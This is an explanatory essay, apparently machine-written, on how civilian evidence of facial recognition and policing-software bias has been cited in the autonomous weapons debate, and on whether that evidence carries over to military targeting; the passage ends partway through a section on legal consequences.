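# Civilian facial recognition bias and policing errors as evidence in the autonomous weapons debate

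## What the civilian evidence measured

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It does this by matching sensor data to a target profile, the set of sensor readings or behaviours used to identify a target. Campaigners, researchers and some governments argue that such weapons would misidentify people, and some groups more often than others. The charge is serious because the law of war's rule of distinction permits attacks only on fighters and military objects, never on civilians. Governments discuss these weapons in Geneva under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that works by consensus. Armies publish little about how well their systems recognise people or objects, so the argument relies on civilian cases: a study of commercial face software called Gender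 Shades, a series of wrongful arrests in the United States, and software used to direct police patrols.

People call these cases algorithmic bias, which means that a system's output deviates systematically from a stated standard. The standard may be statistical, legal or moral, and the civilian studies do not all use the same one.

### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested gender classification, software that labels a face as male or female without identifying the person. In two existing test sets, IJB-A and Adience, lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of the faces, so a product could perform badly on dark-skinned women and still have a high average accuracy. They built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries where women hold many seats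 and where most people have skin towards either the lighter or the darker end of the range. A dermatologist gave the definitive skin labels on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step scale that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the percentage of each group that each product labelled with the wrong sex.

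| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The best-known error rates are the extremes, 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Random guessing would get about half the faces wrong, so an error rate of a third is very poor. But Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men, so dark skin cannot be the only cause of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin type might correlate with facial geometry, or with ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the companies' training data. They also checked whether worse photographs from the African parliaments explained the result. South Africa's portraits were sharp and evenly lit, and on those alone Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8%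 of darker women and no one else. All the photographs were posed and mostly well lit, and the two researchers expected higher error rates on uncontrolled ones.

None of this measured face identification, which is searching a database for the person whose face is in an image, as police do. The products in the study had no database to search and did not name anyone, so the 34.7% figure is not the chance that a police system mistakes a Black woman for someone else. Buolamwini and Gebru left identification to future work.

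The products also changed quickly. When auditors ran the same portraits again in August 2018, all three companies had released new versions. The gap between the best and worst groups had shrunk from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and had halved to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon, which the first audit had left out, misclassified 31.4% of darker women. *Saving Face* (2020) reported that Microsoft's accuracy on gender classification had reached 99.94%, with almost no difference between lighter and darker faces, but the difference was 18 points on another facial analysis task in the same audit. Clarifai, which had not been publicly audited for gender classification before, showed notably larger gaps on that task than Microsoft or Amazon.

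The improvements followed the audit and were mostly limited to the products it covered. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) reports a similar pattern. Microsoft's accuracy on the parliamentary portraits now ranged from 93.4% to 100% across the groups, but an open-source classifier that the researchers trained themselves showed a disparity like the one from 2017. The products also often misjudge different people. On a second face set, Microsoft's software misjudged 440 images of African-American men, and only 169 of those were also misjudged by both of the other classifiers. One product's error rate is therefore a weak guide even to that of another product that does the same job.

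### Face identification and its threshold

Identification software converts each face into a string of numbers and compares an unknown face with every face in a database, called the gallery. Each comparison produces a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and any score at or above it counts as a match. A false positive flags someone the system should not flag, which in this kind of search means returning a match for a person who is not in the gallery. A false negative misses someone the system should detect.

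The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of facial recognition software. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that a higher threshold gives fewer false positives but more false negatives, and a lower one does the reverse. A system normally applies one threshold to everyone because it cannot adjust the threshold for the person in the photograph. Two groups can have very different error rates at that threshold, and NIST identifies this difference as the bias problem.

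False matches also become more likely as the gallery grows. If photographs of two different people match wrongly with probability *f*, a search through *N* strangers gives at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is close to *N* × *f* when that product is small. *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides (Grother, 2026), gives the example of a casino that compares 10,000 visitors a day with a list of 500 known cheats. If *f* is one in a million, each visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, and the casino can expect five false alarms a day.

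In practice *f* differs between groups. In another of Grother's examples the gallery holds 20,000 people from one group, where *f* is 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, where it is 1 in 10 million. A thousand searches for people from each group then produce 200 false positives in the first group and 8 in the second. The number of innocent people whom a system flags therefore depends on three things at once: the algorithm, who is in the gallery, and for whom the police search. (Some algorithms adjust their scores to the size of the gallery, and the simple formula does not hold for them.)

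In December 2019 NIST announced that most of the face recognition algorithms it had tested performed differently across demographic groups. Grother recalls that false matches were more common among women, East Asian and African people, the old and the very young. However, NIST found no detectable difference in false positives across groups for some highly accurate identification algorithms, according to the summary of the report reposted by Explore AI Ethics (2019).

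False negatives and false positives have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false negatives depend heavily on the picture. For example, a camera may underexpose dark skin or sit at the wrong height for a very tall person. False positive rates differ between groups even when the pictures are perfect, and one possible reason is that the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from a group. Better cameras would therefore reduce false negatives but do little about false positives.

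In current results, the gap between demographic groups varies widely by product. Among the examples NIST highlights from its leaderboard, the false positive rate for East Asian women reaches about 200 times that for Eastern European women, and the rate for West African women about 19 times. In the best example, no group exceeds three times the Eastern European women's rate. NIST warns against applying these ratios to other galleries because its own is unbalanced, with 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches fall mostly within a group, though, this imbalance would explain only a factor of about three in the 200-fold gap, and it would understate the gap for West African women. Grother's figures for one-to-one comparisons by a March 2023 algorithm avoid the gallery problem. That algorithm falsely matches two Polish men aged 20 to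 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons, and two Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72.

Police do not always have the best algorithm. In December 2025 the UK government published tests by the National Physical Laboratory (2025) of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, the software British forces use to search the Police National Database. Tom Quinn reports false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black people is nearly 140 times the rate for white people. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that this version dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has updated the software several times since.

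According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, those rates occurred at a lower setting of the system, and that setting was optional. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes documents showing that the bias had been known for over a year, and that police forces had got a corrective measure overturned because it gave them fewer potential suspects. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it disappointing that nobody had told the office, which regulates data protection, earlier. The Home Office replied that it had since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias.

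London's Metropolitan Police use live cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist. At a stricter threshold of 0.6, the cameras raised 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which only 10 were wrong, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science office. These figures don't show how many people on the watchlist the cameras missed.

### From a match to an arrest

A detective searching with a still from a security camera usually sets no minimum similarity score. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, say eight, however low their scores. Grother points out that if the culprit is not in the gallery, the algorithm's false alarm rate is 100%, because every such search lists innocent people. Avoiding a mistaken identification then depends on the person who reviews the list. People are worse than good algorithms at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when they are untrained, tired or looking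 at faces from a group they rarely see. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 and held him for 30 hours after a mistaken facial recognition match. In October 2018 a security camera had filmed a man in a cap stealing watches from a shop. State police ran a still from the video through their face search, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Williams. The report sent to Detroit described the result as a lead for investigators, not grounds for arrest. A detective put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who had seen the theft only on video. The contractor chose Williams. According to an account on TechYes, Williams had been driving home from work at the time of the theft. The department later admitted to "sloppy investigative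 work".

Each step appeared to check the one before, and the line-up was the weakest check because it tested nothing new. The software had proposed Williams because he resembled the man in the still, so someone who knew the thief only from the same video was likely to pick him too. The image was also poor, and Grother shows that very low resolution can produce high similarity scores between images of two different people. Evidence unrelated to faces, such as where Williams was that day, could have revealed the error.

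Detroit has had three such cases. The city settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that its police would no longer make arrests on a face match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. The OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), an automated summary of news reports, says searches have fallen by 91% since 2023. In another of the Detroit cases, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant.

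As of June 2026, the latest count of known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States is fifteen. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* counts Robert Dillon as the fifteenth person. Police took him for a suspect in grainy pictures from Jacksonville Beach. He lived more than 300 miles away and said he had never been there, according to the AI Incident Database's *Wrongfully arrested individuals*. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* counts fourteen, and the Federation of American Scientists found at least nine documented cases by March 2026.

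Most of the fifteen are Black, though Dillon is white. The pattern fits the test results, but it cannot show how much of the harm comes from the software. If a police gallery holds a disproportionate number of Black people, even an algorithm with equal error rates across racial groups will produce more false matches for Black suspects because it has more chances to. Fifteen is a minimum, and it can't be converted into an error rate because nobody knows how many searches American police have run or how many mistaken arrests never became public.

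### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. Critics fear a feedback loop. Officers record more offences in the places they patrol most, which raises the forecast for those places and brings more patrols. The software would then keep forecasting high crime in a neighbourhood that police once watched too closely, whatever its residents did.

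The model used in Los Angeles shows how the loop could arise. It divides the city into squares and gives square *n* an expected crime rate at time *t* of

λₙ(*t*) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ)),

where μₙ is the square's background rate and the sum runs over past events there. Each event, at its time *t*ᵢ, adds some risk (θ sets how much), which then fades at a speed set by ω. Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed drug arrests from Oakland, California, into this model. As Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, summarise the work, an arrest raises λ in its square, the higher λ draws more police, and further arrests raise it again. Racially skewed arrests at the start thus lead to skewed patrols later. But this was a simulation, and no officer ever followed those forecasts.

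Brantingham and colleagues used data from a field trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Officers received a daily map with twenty boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. The map came from an algorithm on randomly chosen days and from a human crime analyst on the others, and the officers did not know which they had. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's (p = 0.70). Inside the boxes, there were roughly twice as many arrests on the algorithm's days, and more crime too. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower on the algorithm's days in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

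The trial by Brantingham and colleagues is better evidence than a simulation, but it addresses a narrower question. It compared software with human analysts, so it could test whether the algorithm made arrests more skewed, but not whether they were already skewed. It counted arrests but not stops or searches. It used data on burglaries and car thefts, which victims mostly report themselves, whereas Lum and Isaac used drug arrests, which depend on where police look. Both results can be right, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge when they say that pessimism may be warranted about systems that use arrest data or personal information.

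The first paper on the Los Angeles trial also had a conflict of interest, because several of its authors, including Brantingham and Mohler, had a financial stake in PredPol, which sold the software. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* notes this conflict and adds that more rigorous tests have found smaller benefits. A randomised trial by RAND in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

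ProPublica's "Machine Bias" (2016), by Julia Angwin and her colleagues, is often cited alongside facial recognition studies, but it examined COMPAS, a questionnaire-based score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Unlike patrol software, which rates places, COMPAS rates individuals, and it does not involve recognising anyone. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had marked 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS answered that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

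Both statements can hold together, and the reason is arithmetical. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of those marked high-risk who do so, and TPR the share of reoffenders whom the score catches. The false positive rate is then

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups reoffend at different rates, a prediction tool with the same positive predictive value and true positive rate for both must have different false positive rates. Whether COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, was biased therefore depends on the standard of fairness used.

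Much of the software in these studies has since left the market or changed hands. Los Angeles police gave up PredPol in 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, which sells its own patrol-planning software, took over part of the business. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Forecasts for places, the kind that Los Angeles tested, remain legal there in 2026. Police use of face identification is growing in Britain, where the government is preparing to roll out live cameras nationwide. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) covers a further test, of an algorithm by the French company Idemia meant for a new national face-matching service.

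## How the evidence was brought into the weapons debate

### UNIDIR's primer

In 2018, more than a year before Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, an introduction to algorithmic bias for the governments discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva. Little had yet been written about bias in weapons, so the institute drew on civilian systems whose failures were already well documented, though the paper does not discuss facial recognition.

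The primer uses "bias" neutrally to mean a "deviation from a standard", whether good or bad, so an algorithm can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. For example, a bank's algorithm may predict defaults more accurately if it uses applicants' race. Using race this way satisfies a statistical standard but breaks the law in many countries. Removing race from the data may not help, because an applicant's address often indicates their race.

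UNIDIR lists five sources of bias, including training data, focus and processing. Training data can cause bias because developers usually build weapons far from the battlefield, and even a difference in soil composition could degrade a weapon's perception. Focus bias occurs when the algorithm uses information it should ignore, such as a legally protected characteristic. Processing bias comes from the way the algorithm transforms its data, and developers sometimes introduce it on purpose to offset a flaw elsewhere.

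Focus and processing bias share a single weapon example, a classifier with so few training samples that it has to assume how common different things are around it. A wrong assumption can matter a great deal. Suppose a certain sensor reading is nine times as likely to come from a military vehicle as from a civilian one. If half the vehicles in the area are military, a vehicle that gives this reading has a 90% chance of being military. If only one in twenty is military, the chance falls to 32%. If a weapon assumed that half the vehicles were military when only one in twenty was, most of the vehicles it hit because of that reading would be civilian.

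The remaining two sources of bias are the responsibility of the people who use the weapon. Transfer context bias arises when they use it in a setting it was not built for, such as when a weapon that works on open terrain is used in a crowded city. Commanders are supposed to prevent this, but UNIDIR points out that armies have a well-documented habit of using weapons in ways their designers never intended. Interpretation bias arises when the user misunderstands the output. In the primer's example, a weapon fires on ships that cross a boundary, but its commander wrongly believes that it can tell enemy ships from friendly ones. It will fire on friendly ships that cross the boundary but not on hostile ships that stay just outside it.

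None of these weapon examples involves race or sex. Unequal treatment of groups comes up only in the civilian cases of lending, reoffending scores, and hiring. The primer cites neither Gender Shades nor any wrongful arrest, and it discusses policing mainly to explain why arrest records are skewed. On reoffending, it relies on ProPublica's "Machine Bias" and adds that users misread the scores as the chance that someone would commit another crime, when they predicted the chance of another arrest.

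UNIDIR uses a hiring example to caution that unequal outcomes alone do not prove moral or legal bias. A warehouse may hire more men than women because the job requires lifting 40 kilograms. If the hiring algorithm considers only that requirement, UNIDIR argues, it is presumably unbiased. The measure itself must also be fair. Exam scores, for instance, partly reflect who could afford tutoring.

The link to weapons rests on a single claim, that weapons' algorithms are "not qualitatively different" from those in other systems. They too can be trained on poor data, use the wrong information or end up in the wrong setting. This describes how bias can get in, but doesn't predict which people a weapon would misjudge, or how often. UNIDIR was more worried that bias would make weapons behave in unexpected ways and so make them harder for people to control. It listed a ban as one of several options.

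### Faces and policing

Noel Sharkey, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, raised facial recognition in the debate the same year. His post *The impact of gender and race bias in AI* appeared on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which does not treat posts there as its own position. In it, he responds to an imagined defender of autonomous weapons who proposes facial recognition as an objective basis for killing in urban warfare.

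Sharkey's first evidence came from British police cameras. The campaign group Big Brother Watch had found that on average 95% of the cameras' matches were wrong, rising to 98% for the Metropolitan Police at London's Notting Hill Carnival. These figures are shares of alerts, so they partly reflect how rare wanted people were. In a large crowd with very few of them, most alerts will be false even if the software rarely errs. The figures also don't compare one group with another, although Sharkey mentions that the carnival is Afro-Caribbean. And they are out of date, since false alerts made up a tiny share of the Metropolitan Police's total in 2024–25. Still, the share of false alerts would be the right measure of the danger from a weapon that fired at every alert.

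Sharkey also cited an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) test in which Amazon's software compared photographs of members of the US Congress with 25,000 police mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members, a disproportionate number of them African-American or Latino. The test involved face identification, so it was closer to the task of finding a particular enemy than Gender Shades, which he also cited.

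Sharkey attributed such failures to machine learning's tendency to smooth away unusual examples. This is useful for steadying a robot's arm but harmful when the unusual examples are people from a minority. Google had illustrated the effect with a system trained on people's drawings of shoes. Most people drew flat ones, and the system then classified high heels as "not shoes". Anyone can see that mistake, but Sharkey argued that nobody would know which minorities a targeting system had misclassified.

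Predictive policing was only one item in Sharkey's list of unjust systems, but Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, gives it a larger role on its web page about race. The coalition describes the feedback loop between crime statistics and patrols in poor neighbourhoods. It also argues that face recognition learns from training sets that favour light-skinned, masculine faces, and warns that automated violence risks more "biased killings". The page names no study for these claims.

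The newsletters that campaigners circulated around the Geneva talks were similarly general. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, publishes them as the *CCW Report*, and its director, Ray Acheson, wrote the editorials. The August editorial, in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 4* (2021), makes the fuller case, mentioning harm in policing, migration enforcement and biometrics and referring readers to UNIDIR's work and to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. The September editorial, in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 6* (2021), lists incarceration, refusal at borders and misidentification among the harms that AI already causes, and concludes that putting it into weapons will "inevitably" lead to grave violations. Neither editorial names Gender Shades.

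UNIDIR itself cited the study at the end of that year, in Chandler's *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (2021). Chandler gave the study's error rates for darker-skinned women and added that a later evaluation had found lower ones. The primer had counted any deviation from a standard as bias, but Chandler defined gender bias as the ways in which one gender is privileged over others, and she noted that an algorithm with no statistical bias could still have it. Under this definition, a weapon could be biased even if it made no more mistakes about women than about men. She recommended a moratorium or ban on military AI that could continue or worsen gender-based harm.

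Face recognition has since become a standard part of the case against autonomous weapons. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023) cites products that work better on light-skinned, masculine faces, then warns that bias in weapons can be a matter of life and death. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) goes furthest, adding speech recognition that works worse for Black speakers and comparing weapons with predictive policing. If a database of combatants or criminals contains too many people from one group, a weapon that uses it might target that group disproportionately.

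Human Rights Watch's report bases its argument on gender and disability as well as race. A weapon trained on military records, where most fighters are men, might misclassify male civilians as fighters. People with disabilities might move in ways that the software classifies as a threat, or carry a cane that it mistakenly identifies as a gun. One scholar tested a model that a weapon could use and found that it would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair. More data strengthened the model's prediction that wheelchairs go forwards. This is more direct evidence than a face test, though it concerns one model in one situation.

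Concern about autonomous weapons does not always rest on bias. *Emerging Technology*, a summary by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, names accidental and unintended escalation of conflicts as a concern and does not mention bias. Individual writers in the association's magazine, *Arms Control Today*, give their own views. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, Klare (2019) doubted that a robot could tell a fighter's pickup truck from a civilian's, and cited an experiment in which software repeatedly mistook a turtle for a rifle. In *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the Austrian official Alexander Kmentt warned in two sentences that biased datasets could harm marginalised communities, but he cited no civilian study or case.

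### The argument step by step

The texts that do argue from bias differ in detail, but they share a line of reasoning:

1. Civilian systems make more errors about some groups of people than about others.
2. Autonomous weapons use the same techniques and similar data.
3. Autonomous weapons will therefore also make more errors about some groups than about others.
4. When a weapon makes such an error, it can kill.

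The civilian evidence supports the first step well if "errors" includes wrong sex labels, false matches, missed faces and mistaken risk scores, but these are very different things for a weapon. A person the weapon fails to notice is safe if it attacks people it recognises, but may die if it is supposed to hold fire when civilians are near. The Global Observatory's *AI is Often Biased* (2021) gives an example of the second case, in which the system does not recognise a woman of colour near a military fortification as human. It also warns that face recognition could make men "hyper-visible" as targets whether or not they are fighters. An error rate from a civilian test can't show which of these dangers a weapon would create unless we also know what the weapon does with the result.

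Bode (2024), a political scientist writing on the same Red Cross blog as Sharkey, gives two reasons for the second step. Armed forces increasingly work with civilian technology companies, and both use techniques such as machine learning, which raise similar concerns about bias. She adds that military training data may be even narrower, since it may come from one conflict and one type of operation. Chandler cites a 2020 statement by Nand Mulchandani, then chief technology officer of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, that the data behind AI systems at the time did not represent the world's terrain or its faces.

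In the third step, the claims grow stronger from one text to the next. UNIDIR's primer held that weapon algorithms may learn from problematic data and could be misused. Bode writes that military systems "will likely" contain bias. Human Rights Watch reports the error rates from Gender Shades, then writes "It follows that" people of colour would be more likely than others to be misidentified by a weapon equipped with AI, and so at greater risk of wrongful attack. But the fact that civilian products and weapons share a technique shows only that unequal errors are possible. The size of the errors and the group they affect can vary greatly between products that do the same job, as they did in Gender Shades. Concluding that a particular weapon would be biased against darker-skinned people requires testing that weapon, or at least its recognition software.

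The last step needs the least defence. Robert Williams went home and later won a settlement, but Sharkey observes that nobody can overturn a decision once it has killed someone. He adds that errors in war are harder to discover. Outside researchers and campaigners exposed many of the civilian biases because they could buy the products or demand police records. In a conflict, people can rarely learn who the dead were or whether they were lawful targets, so a biased weapon might go uncorrected for a long time. The prospect of fatal errors going undetected could justify caution even if the third step shows only a possibility, and Sharkey asks governments to take a precautionary approach.

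Some objections to autonomous weapons do not depend on these steps. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine that reduces people to data points violates their dignity even if it never makes a mistake. Better software could resolve the objection about bias but not the one about dignity.

### Mistaken identity and deliberate profiling

Campaigners often combine the argument above with a different charge, that armies will deliberately build discrimination into weapons. Acheson separated the two in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (2025), a talk at a United Nations side event that October, warning first of mistakes in identifying targets and then of a bias that "would not be a mistake at all". Someone could program a weapon to attack people with certain markers or identities.

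The precedent is American "signature strikes", drone attacks on people whose names the attackers may not know but whose behaviour fits a pattern. Acheson fears that weapons could be programmed with such patterns. The talk's other example is Lavender, a system that Israel has used in Gaza. *+972 Magazine* reported that Lavender marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. One of its sources said that the human check took about 20 seconds and consisted of confirming that the target was male. Lavender is a decision support system, because a person still approves each attack, so it is evidence about how armies use software to choose targets, not about how autonomous weapons perform.

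Profiling of this kind does not require technical error. If an army treats every adult man in an area as a fighter, software that recognises men perfectly will carry out the policy more thoroughly than software that makes mistakes. Lower error rates would therefore not fix the problem. Evidence for the charge would come from the rules an army applies, such as its targeting orders or its instructions to developers, rather than from the error rates in Gender Shades. The legal objection also differs, as Human Rights Watch points to the ban in the law of war on "adverse distinction" by race, sex, religion and similar characteristics, which applies whether or not the software works as intended. In a written submission to the UN Secretary-General, *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Acheson calls it gender-based violence to use a person's sex as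 a stand-in for being a militant.

Harm from a skewed database falls between error and intent. If a weapon compares faces with a watchlist on which one ethnic group is heavily overrepresented, members of that group will suffer more false matches, as they do with a police gallery, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone. Nobody has to intend this result, and testing the algorithm alone would not reveal it. Predictive policing is a better parallel for this problem than for mistaken identity, since the complaint about patrol software is that it accurately reproduces the patterns in skewed records.

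### Checking the citations

Gender Shades tested whether software could tell women from men in portraits, and Sharkey and Human Rights Watch both describe it that way. Chandler and Bode describe it more loosely. Chandler calls the products "facial-recognition algorithms", though she correctly reports rates of misclassification. Bode writes that the software recognised male faces far more accurately than female ones, and that the worst product did not recognise the faces of dark-skinned women a third of the time. In those cases the product had labelled the women as men, but a reader would conclude from Bode's wording that it had failed to detect their faces or identify them.

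The footnote in Acheson's talk cites only Gender Shades for four claims: that face recognition struggles with people of colour, that voice recognition struggles with women and with accents from outside North America, that software labels anyone photographed in a kitchen as a woman, and that a program's prediction about a woman of colour led to a denial of bail. Gender Shades bears only on the first claim, and only if sex labels count as recognition. It contains no test of voices, kitchen photographs or bail decisions. Acheson's submission, sent six months earlier, has the same list and footnote, but two sentences later it correctly refers to bias in "gender classification", citing the follow-up audit by Raji and Buolamwini.

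Both of Acheson's texts also cite ProPublica's "Machine Bias" for the claim that predictive policing software relies on racial profiling. That investigation examined scores that predict reoffending, not software that directs patrols. The same note cites an explainer by the Brennan Center for Justice that does cover predictive policing.

Campaigners usually cite the wrong study for the claim that face recognition makes more mistakes about people of colour. Much better evidence supports it, including NIST's tests and the British results for Cognitec's software. Those tests measured face identification, so they would have suited an argument about mistaken targets far better.

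## Whether the evidence carries over to military target recognition

In *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), the campaign group Privacy International accepts that face recognition in policing is "intrinsically distinct" from armed conflict, where conditions are uncontrolled, targets change quickly and oversight is limited. The group treats this difference as a further danger, because software may fail in a setting it was not built for. But it also makes it harder to infer a weapon's error rates from a civilian test.

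*InsideBias* (2020), a paper on face software, warned that press coverage of a study of three commercial face products invited false generalisations about "AI at large". Bias can depend on factors such as the task, the training method, the measure of performance and the camera. In research cited in the paper, one algorithm did much worse on dark-skinned people than on light-skinned people with images from some cameras, but did better with images from others. A weapon may carry a thermal or radar sensor, which differs from a police camera far more than two cameras differ from each other.

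### Ships, radars and vehicles

One reply to the argument from facial recognition bias is that many autonomous weapons target ships, radars or vehicles and don't analyse faces. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, makes this reply only implicitly. It points out that civilians are rare or easy to identify in some environments, such as underwater and in air defence, but it was discussing civilian casualties in general.

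The reply succeeds for a weapon that homes in on radar signals, since Gender Shades and the NIST tests have no bearing on how well it recognises a radar. It is weaker when an object becomes a target because of how people use it. The most detailed treatment of such cases is *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by Laura Bruun and Marta Bo of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They interviewed five experts and held a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases, so their findings are expert judgements, not measurements.

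In one case, loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, searched for weapons stores and temporary command centres by their shape, layout and building materials. Unlike a weapons store, which is military by nature, a house becomes a command centre only through use, so the software has to interpret the activity of people coming and going. The experts warned that it might mistake a local religious practice for enemy activity. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) gives a similar example, in which software meant to recognise protected buildings was trained mainly on Western ones, such as churches. A weapon that does not use facial recognition could therefore still put a religious minority at greater risk.

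Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would allow AI-enabled autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. In a summary for the Red Cross blog, Bruun and Bo write that attacks on clearly identifiable military objects in areas without civilians carry a low risk of harm from bias. The reply and its critics largely agree on this point.

### Uniforms

Soldiers usually wear uniforms and emblems that show which side they are on, a cue that police photographs lack. This reply is also implied rather than stated. Bruun and Bo come closest to stating it when they contrast "clear visual cues" like uniforms with the assumptions an army must make about fighters without uniforms.

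Many fighters wear no uniform. In a war between states, soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the armed forces. In a civil war, whether someone is a lawful target depends mainly on what they do, so a target profile has to rely on indirect signs. An army might, for example, treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status even though migrant workers in the area commonly use them, or target a group of armed men who are hunting or celebrating. These mistakes would fall on particular communities, but they have nothing to do with skin tone, and tests of facial recognition could not predict them.

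A uniform also does not show whether a soldier has surrendered. At the SIPRI workshop, the experts considered a munition that would hold fire if it detected arms raised above the head. Signs of surrender vary between cultures, and surrender is rare enough that training data contain few examples. Most participants agreed that an AI weapon unable to recognise culturally specific signs of surrender could not lawfully attack people.

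### Testing and legal review

Armies test their weapons, and many also review whether a new weapon would be lawful. The United States has argued in Geneva that testing and legal review are both essential to applying the law of war. Shops can buy facial recognition software without any comparable legal review.

In its primer, UNIDIR doubted that such reviews would necessarily capture the information needed to judge bias. Arms control has traditionally concentrated on a weapon and its intended uses, but bias often comes from the weapon's history, such as the source of its training data or the setting its developers had in mind. Good performance in one known setting is also weak evidence of good performance in another. Bode adds that systems later found to be biased had worked well enough in testing. If military data are as scarce and as tied to a single conflict as she suspects, the test data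 may have the same gaps as the training data.

These are reasons to improve reviews, and SIPRI recommends using them to check training data and to compare errors across demographic groups. That may be difficult. Collecting representative data about a local population requires more surveillance of it. Private companies build many of the underlying models before anyone knows where an army will use them, and some technical experts think that machine learning systems are too opaque to audit adequately. Some government officials told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but it is unclear how many governments would insist on this.

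### Machines and soldiers

Even a biased machine might make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier. UNIDIR attributes similar arguments to the roboticist Ronald Arkin and to Mary Cummings of Duke University, who suggest that weapons could make less emotional, fairer or legally better decisions than people, especially under stress. In a related US government paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), existing military practice was used to identify ways of protecting civilians. *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), a later US statement to the GGE, proposed a catalogue of such benefits, including automated target identification "to improve speed, precision, and accuracy". Jevglevskaja and Liivoja complain in *Balancing the lopsided debate on autonomous weapon systems* that the GGE has paid limited attention to the possible benefits.

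Bode answers that the contrast between machines and human judgement is false, because people's choices shape the software at every stage, from collecting data to acting on the output. UNIDIR acknowledges that human operators are biased too, but credits them with common sense and a better grasp of context. Bode's answer shows how software can inherit human bias, but not that software makes more mistakes than soldiers do. To find out, researchers would have to give soldiers and software the same scenes to judge and compare their errors for each group of people, much as the Los Angeles trial compared an algorithm with crime analysts.

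### Legal consequences

SIPRI defines bias more narrowly than UNIDIR did, as an unintended inclination towards or against certain people that is systemic and unfair. This excludes deliberate profiling. Such bias can harm civilians if a system mistakes them for threats, as with the prepaid phones, or fails to detect them near a target.

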